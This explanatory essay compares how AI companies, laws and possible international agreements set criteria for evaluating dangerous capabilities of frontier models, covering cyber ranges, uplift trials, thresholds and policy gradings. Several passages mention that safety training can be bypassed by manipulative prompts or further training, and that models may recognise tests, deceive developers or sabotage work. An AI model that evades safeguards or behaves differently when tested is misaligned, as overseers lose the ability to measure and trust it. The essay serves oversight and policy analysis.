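# Who should set the standard for evaluating frontier AI: the companies or an international agreement?

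## What has to be decided when a frontier model is evaluated?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests it for abilities that people could misuse to do serious damage. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests inform whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards go with it. Someone has to decide which tests to run and which results are unacceptable. Developers currently make most of those choices about their own models, but countries could agree on a common standard instead.

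Most of the capabilities at issue are dual-use, meaning that they serve both useful and seriously harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the company that wants to repair them and the criminal who wants to exploit them in a cyberattack. A model that explains to a vaccine laboratory why its virus culture keeps failing could explain the same thing to someone growing a pathogen to release as a weapon.

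In export control, "dual-use" has an older and narrower meaning, covering goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from around mid-2024, found no multilateral consensus that advanced AI as such belongs in this category. The US executive order on AI of 2023, since revoked, applied the label to general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Act does not use it for AI models. The brief takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. That agreement excludes software that is generally available to the public, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot that anyone can open. This disagreement is probably less of an obstacle to testing than it sounds, because governments can agree that help with growing a pathogen is dangerous without first classifying the whole technology.

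An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or what it tends to do. A model may be able to write an attack program and still refuse when a user asks for one. Anthropic uses "safety eval" for tests of what a model tends to do. Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to measure what a model could do if it didn't refuse, because its safety training might be bypassed. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, warned that even people with few resources could do this with manipulative prompts or a little further training. Elicitation is the testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability, which includes using better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts and further training.

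Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes studies that measure uplift against a baseline such as internet access without AI. A capability threshold is the level of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt.

### What the main kinds of test can show

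The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. In biology, one widely used set covers knowledge that might interest someone planning a weapon, and another covers practical research tasks. Developers can finish these tests within days and repeat them on every new model. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the experts' report of the same name.

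A score like that is evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a novice using the model could do the laboratory work or get hold of the materials. The score can also overstate or understate what the model knows. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that test questions leak into training data and that developers can optimise for any task precise enough to grade automatically. Both inflate scores. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, and on dangerous topics a low score sometimes only means that the model refused to answer. Question sets work best for clearing weak models. If a new model does consistently worse than one already in safe use, and the testers have ruled out refusals, there is little reason to investigate further. Question sets are much less useful near a threshold, where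 a small rise in the score could correspond to a real change in what people can do.

Testers can measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by having it attempt them. The simpler test is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Each task tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must complete a long series of steps to reach the attacker's goal. Its range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's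 Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

It is hard to attribute a completed range to memorised answers, but it is unclear how closely the simulation resembles a real target. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold. By December the institute had a harder range, which the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute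 had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do without them, and a customer using the public version might get much less.

Nobody can rehearse a biological attack, so the closest equivalent to a rehearsal is a trial with people. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, one with the model and the other with only ordinary online resources, and ask both to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The difference in the groups' success is called the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum regards this sort of simulation, which measures what people achieve, as the most direct measure of risk widely available.

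Such a trial can mislead too. The organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find, so the task is easier than it would be outside the trial. If the groups are small, a real effect can disappear in statistical noise, and a trial that finds nothing may only have had too few participants. Trials are also so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically and applying the findings to similar models. A company may then release its newest model on the basis of question sets and a trial of the model's predecessor.

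### Six decisions

A result from any of these tests means little until someone has decided six things: which harms count, which tests serve as proxies for them, how much effort testers should put into drawing out the model's abilities, where to set the threshold, who runs the tests and sees the results, and what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

Evaluations of frontier models usually cover a short list of harms. Members of the Frontier Model Forum concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and models that act or do AI research autonomously. Bengio and colleagues also limited their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier, dropping bias, privacy and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. There are good reasons to keep the list short, but doing so is a choice about whose injuries count in a release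 decision, and a model can pass every test and still cause harm that isn't on the list.

Choosing tests for those harms requires a theory of how they would happen. Developers often ask experts what stops most would-be attackers today, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and then test whether the model removes that obstacle. But the theory can miss other routes to harm. A model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats might still help an attacker in a way the testers never examined, and two models that each fail the test might succeed when someone uses them together.

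Evaluators have to decide how much computing time and how many attempts to give a model, which is partly a question of money. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a low score may reflect the test's setup, because many models do better with more of both. Testers usually ration computing time in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute caps one set of cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and that the cap understates what the models can do. On its cyber ranges, the institute has allowed up to 100 million tokens. Both limits are defensible, because the low one suits comparisons between years and the high one comes closer to what a well-funded attacker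 could manage.

Setting the threshold requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which no test can supply. Expert human performance is a common reference point, on the assumption that a novice who remains well below expert level even with the model's help poses little additional danger. Some developers instead consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is reasonable for a single release, but over a series of releases each model raises the baseline for the next, so the total risk can grow while each increase looks small. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

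Much depends on the number of attempts and the threshold, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of breaking into a simulated company network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Suppose also that one tester sets the threshold at a 50% chance of a break-in and another at 80%.

| Attempts allowed (invented example) | Chance of at least one break-in | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 80% |
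|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Passes | Passes |
| 5 | 67% | Fails | Passes |
| 10 | 89% | Fails | Fails |

"Passes" here means that the model stays below the threshold and needs no further safeguards. The model is the same in every row, yet a developer that allows one attempt can truthfully report a pass under either threshold, while a tester who allows ten can truthfully report a failure under both. The right row depends on the attacker one has in mind. Thesis9 gives the estimated computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy as $50. At around that price, an attacker could make ten attempts unless the early failures alerted the defenders.

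Whether a real result crosses a threshold can also depend on how the threshold is defined. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which would cross a threshold of "can complete the attack" but not one of "completes it more often than not". A newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, succeeded in 6 of 10 and would cross both, so the outcome also depends on which version the testers receive.

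Who runs the tests affects how much others can trust the results. Most developers keep their testers apart from the staff who build the model, and some also separate them from the executives who decide on release, but these testers still work for the company that wants to sell the product. Outside testers are more independent, but they may need special access that only the developer can give, such as a version of the model with fewer refusals. Who sees the results also matters, because if a developer acts on a finding it keeps private, nobody outside can check whether the finding supported the action.

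Someone also has to decide what follows from a test result. Under some developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that tie test results to action, reaching a threshold triggers safeguards fixed in advance. Under others, it triggers a further assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, which leaves more to the assessor's judgement. The consequence can be a release to a limited group of users, a delay or a halt to development, and it need not be the same everywhere. An opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, observes that countries could standardise their evaluations even if some make them mandatory and others leave them voluntary.

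### Writing the criteria and running the tests

The power to write the criteria for evaluating a model is distinct from the power to run the tests. Whoever writes the criteria chooses which harms to consider, which tests to use, how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, and where to set the threshold. The tester then applies those choices to a particular model. School exams separate the two roles in a similar way, where an exam board sets the paper and the pass mark, and teachers supervise the exam.

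Different bodies can hold these powers in AI as well, and the weakness depends on the arrangement. If a developer writes the criteria and hires an outside firm to run the tests, the firm can catch sloppy or dishonest testing but cannot change a threshold that is too lenient. If a government writes the criteria and the developer runs the tests, the threshold may be sound, but the developer may not try hard to draw out the model's ability. With Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute designed and ran its own range, so it held both powers over that test, but it did not control the consequence. Its report ended with security advice for organisations, and Anthropic decided who received the model, offering it before general release to several organisations that wanted to secure their own systems.

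*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts eleven jurisdictions, including the EU, India and Singapore, that now have an institute or similar body that tests AI models. Testing capacity is therefore spreading beyond the companies, but an institute with skilled testers and good access can still be measuring models against a threshold that the developer set. Under an international agreement, governments could instead set the criteria together and leave the testing to national institutes, private evaluators or even the developers.

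## Who sets the criteria now?

Developers wrote the first criteria for frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that each company publish a policy tying its test results to safeguards, and Anthropic released the first one that September. Google published its own on May 17, 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies.

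### The promise made in Seoul

The UK and South Korea hosted the summit, and the British government published the promise as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China.

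Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating the thresholds at which it would consider an unmitigated risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. A summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, makes clear that each company decides for itself what is intolerable. A company could therefore keep its promise even if its competitors thought its threshold was reckless.

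There was a case for starting this way, since the developers knew their models best and no government had a tested threshold. The arrangement may also have looked temporary. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, a British government announcement, reports that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Only the companies' thresholds had a deadline, the next summit, in France in early 2025.

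### What twelve policies share

Four more companies later joined the original 16. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. The table gives METR's count of the policies that included each element.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
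| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Commitment to draw out full capabilities in tests | 7 |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, which explains why nearly every policy covers them. The last row matters more for evaluation, because a threshold offers little protection unless testers try hard to draw out what the model can do. The count also shows only whether a policy includes an element, so a firm commitment and a vague intention score the same.

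The policies agree most on which harms to test for. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer companies cover models that copy themselves across servers, persuade people on a large scale or deceive their developers. Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates instead on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

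The companies differ much more on how to recognise danger. xAI and Magic, two American developers, rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the science is young. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a dangerous model might not cross them if a competitor already offered one just as dangerous.

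Some of the agreement comes from companies reading each other's work. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports in a footnote on the wider discussion behind the document. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Their specialists use it to compare methods and write guidance, such as its 2025 report on capability assessments. This can spread a good testing method quickly, but the Forum doesn't set its members' thresholds, approve their releases or penalize members that ignore its guidance.

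### The thresholds of three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have the most developed frameworks, and all three have revised them since Seoul. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, and Google's framework is at version 3.1, from April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) found that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September. Google assessed a model against the framework's levels in October.

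OpenAI's published edition, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is much older, dating from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new edition was on the way, but OpenAI was still judging models by the old thresholds in September.

The table below paraphrases the three companies' thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open new ones.

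| Risk | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers novel weapons: the model replaces scarce world-leading expertise. | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process with no human involved. | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A lower level covers significant but not severe harm. |
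| Cyber | No threshold. | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. Critical: finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develops ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at about five times the 2024 speed. | Acceleration: people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially. Automation: it can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost. |

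The companies also disagree about whether some harms belong in these documents. Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulating people's beliefs. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and deals with it through rules on how its models behave and what customers may do with them, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage important work.

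The three companies' criteria for biology are fairly similar and differ mainly in what they compare the model with. OpenAI measures its High level against the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers whether a team would otherwise have had to recruit a rare specialist, for instance in a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops each release from making the next one look harmless, but the choice of year still matters, because help that a 2023 model already gave would count as uplift under OpenAI's baseline and might not under Anthropic's.

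The thresholds for AI research are the hardest to compare. Anthropic defines doubling as achieving in one year the progress that would otherwise take two. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years, or one year at double speed, bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

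A small difference in wording has already mattered here. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. Google's acceleration threshold is about what people have already done with a model. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. Automation may have gone further at one company than at the other, but the two could also have reached opposite answers from similar facts.

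### Ability and expected harm

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes something a model can do. Google calls its thresholds capability levels, but its cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm would probably follow if the model had no safeguards. To apply it, Google has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, with and without the model.

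A simplified formula for the additional expected harm is (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × D. N is the number of attacks people attempt in a year, p is the share that succeed, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. The subscript 0 stands for a world without generative AI, and 1 for a world with the model.

Suppose one company sets its capability threshold at breaking into a simulated company network without human help. A model that can do this has crossed the threshold. Suppose also that another company sets its threshold at $1 billion of additional damage a year, and that each successful attack causes $5 million in damage.

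| Invented example | Attacks attempted | Share that succeed | Total damage | Additional damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 200 | 10% | $100 million | – |
| Model available, targets well defended | 200 | 12% | $120 million | $20 million |
| Model available, many new attackers, weak defences | 1,000 | 60% | $3 billion | $2.9 billion |

The model and its test results are the same in both rows, but the model is far below the harm threshold when targets are well defended and well above it when defences are weak and there are many new attackers.

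A threshold based on harm is hard to check, though it seems sensible because people ultimately care about harm. Harm depends partly on the number of attackers and the state of everyone's defences, and no test of the model can measure either. A company that wants to release a model has to estimate both, and an outsider will struggle to disprove an estimate that favours release. Checking whether a model completed an attack is much easier, but a threshold based on capability can require expensive safeguards for an ability that few people would ever misuse.

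In practice companies combine the two, because crossing a capability threshold leads to a judgement about the harm that remains after safeguards. For example, OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company by September 1 that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI required stronger safeguards rather than withholding the model. Its framework requires those safeguards during development as well as at release.

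Google's framework similarly allows the release of a model that has crossed a threshold, if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. Google may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, how often anyone has attempted this sort of misuse, and whether competitors already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. So Google uses a fixed baseline to determine whether a model crosses the threshold, but its decision to release the model can depend partly on a baseline that changes with what competitors offer.

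Company officers make these final judgements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve if the argument rests largely on the risks that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how harm could occur and assesses the risk left after safeguards. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed Google's latest changes but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

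The companies see limits in this arrangement too. Google wrote that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of competitors and, separately, a stricter set of measures it thinks every developer should take, which it does not commit to meeting alone. It would prefer third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

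### What the laws add

Publishing a framework is now a legal duty in California and New York. The EU relies on frameworks through its Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. In all three places, each company still sets its own thresholds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses and comply with it. The law's main addition is a fine of up to $1 million for breaking a published promise. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and employees who raise concerns are protected. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not specify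 how capable a model may become before the company must act.

SB 53 may therefore encourage companies to promise less, or to promise it vaguely, because a lenient threshold is easy to meet and a company that misses a strict one risks a fine. Publishing the documents partly counters this, since competitors, journalists and customers can compare them.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The office could give New York officials the expertise to question a developer's framework, but it would not give them their own threshold to use instead.

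The EU Code is the most specific about what the criteria must contain. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the Code as also requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches its top tier must therefore add a higher one, but the company decides how high. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act itself.

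Developers have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's law and the EU Code, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal limits on computing power that the Preparedness Framework does not use, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic, too, deals with legal definitions outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. The thresholds the public discusses may therefore not be the ones a regulator could enforce.

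### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable at cyberattacks for general release. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

The decision rested mainly on Anthropic's own tests with real software. Existing cyber benchmarks had become too easy to reveal much, so its researchers had the model search widely used programs for unreported flaws. Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The researchers also tested whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus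 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because a program's maintainers can confirm that a flaw is real. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's total, because the company responsibly kept most of the details private until maintainers had time to fix the flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. The model succeeded on the institute's cyber range, The Last Ones, which supported Anthropic's view that it differed from earlier models. But the range was an undefended network, so the test could not establish how dangerous a public release would have been.

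Anthropic chose eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The list made sense for repairing software, because billions of people use the partners' products and the repairs would protect far more people than had access to the model.

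The public, Anthropic's ordinary customers and security researchers outside the chosen organisations could not use the model. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. A bank or power company elsewhere would benefit when a partner repaired a shared product, but it could not search its own software with the model unless Anthropic gave it access. The launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, but not OpenAI.

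No published threshold required any of this. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, and the company said at the time that the decision did not follow from the policy's requirements. Days earlier, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to take precautions beyond those the policy required, such as pausing development. This freedom let the company act on a danger that its written thresholds did not cover, and a rigid rule might have worked less well. But without a written criterion, outsiders could not tell what result would have shown that the model was safe to release, or whether Anthropic would treat its next model the same way. Under the same policy, another developer could have sold an identical model to everyone without breaking any commitment.

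Other developers later made different decisions about releasing their models. OpenAI released Astra with added safeguards after finding that the model had crossed the Critical cyber threshold. Google at first gave only a restricted group access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

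## How well have company-set criteria worked?

Nobody can count the disasters the companies' criteria have prevented, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have graded the companies' written policies, and have retested some of the same models and got different scores. Companies have also had to act on several alarming results from their own tests.

### Grading the policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, and drew the criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met in an exemplary way. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria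 by importance and sorted them into four groups that counted equally.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all 12 | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 8% | 18% | 51% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 28% |
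| Safeguards | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 11% | 7% | 20% | 75% |

The last column is for a hypothetical company that copied the highest-scoring existing provision for each criterion. Such a company would score nearly three times the median.

Almost no policy explains how the company would notice a danger that isn't already on its list. Eight of the 12 policies scored zero on this, and the other four scored 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

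No company stated the maximum risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But if its experts thought a new model had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to harm on that scale, they could not tell from OpenAI's framework whether that risk was too high.

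Nuclear power and aviation may be the wrong industries to use as a standard for AI companies' criteria. Those industries learned from decades of accidents, and their engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of past failures. There is no comparable record of epidemics started with a chatbot's help. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field.

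The objection is strong for risk analysis, where even the best provisions combined reach only 28%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. The objection is much weaker for governance. A company can appoint an internal auditor or a risk committee without any new science, and the gap between 20% and 75% suggests that most companies haven't adopted practices that some of their peers already have.

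The individual scores deserve less trust than the gaps. They measure what a company wrote, so a lenient threshold can score as well as a strict one, and a company may do more or less than it promised. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the customary report on its test results, although it had committed to sharing them in its framework. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but the website AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

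### Scores that came out too low

Even an excellent policy fails if the tests miss what a model can do. The June 2025 blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* collected cases in which another tester or method produced a much higher score than the company first reported.

| Test | Company's first result | Other result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Elicitation, scoring method or both |
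| One set of cyber tests | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) | Better elicitation |
| AI research test | About 0.15 (Google DeepMind) | About 0.72 (Google DeepMind, recalculated) | Several attempts instead of one |

Anthropic was using the test to find out how much its next model, Sonnet 3.7, had improved, and measured a rise from 0.21 to 0.24. The gap between METR's figure and Anthropic's was ten times as large as that rise. Anthropic did warn that the scores weren't directly comparable. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* points out that METR's way of reporting results may explain part of the gap, and that Anthropic ran one of the tasks only four times even though results varied widely between trials. So we can't tell from this comparison how much ability Anthropic missed.

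Meta argued that its model's low scores ruled out dangerous cyber ability. That argument failed when the model scored higher, although the model still wasn't dangerous.

Google DeepMind's two numbers are both correct but measure different things, since a user who can recognise a good answer may ask several times and keep the best one. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate quite easily.

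The blog post describes its examples as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that developers sometimes under-measured their models, but not how often.

Companies also often failed to explain why a score was reassuring. OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and the company called the fourth nearly saturated, meaning too easy to be informative. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold without saying what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison.

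*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on sample test material and on elicitation conditions, meaning how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. Without knowing those conditions, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a weak test.

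All of this evidence is about models the companies have long since replaced. Comparisons as direct as METR's are harder to find for 2026, partly because the companies' claims have changed. In 2025 they mostly argued that their models were below the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and underestimating those capabilities helped that argument. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI themselves announced alarming results from tests of their models' cyber capabilities. The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's view of the model, but Anthropic had run different tests, so the scores can't be compared directly.

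The newer difficulty is measuring how a model behaves when it may know it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, came out on September 3. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the section on alignment, which covers whether a model does what people want. It warned that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh it against evidence that the model can recognise tests. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but it came after the release decision. METR found a similar weakness in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. It agreed that the risk was probably low, but not that the company's evidence could rule out misalignment.

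### Thresholds that moved

Companies can also change the threshold that a score has to cross. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. There are good reasons to revise. The first version set requirements for models that nobody had built yet, and it would be foolish to keep a threshold after learning that it measures the wrong thing.

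Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks is harder to defend on those grounds. The company deferred setting a cyber threshold in version 2 and dropped the idea in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Within two months it had a model whose cyber abilities it considered too dangerous for general release. Its staff recognised the danger and acted on it, but they did so without a cyber threshold in the written criteria.

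Version 3.0 also made a larger change. It removed the original policy's commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic reached a new capability level before it had adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. An Anthropic executive also told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

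*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argues that the company never bound itself irrevocably. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This answers the charge of bad faith quite well. It also means that the commitment to pause always depended on what competitors did, which many outsiders who relied on it probably hadn't understood.

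Google DeepMind reworded its framework between February and September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the two editions.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Substantially speeds up progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially speeds up progress compared with "historical rates" |
| Cyber | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
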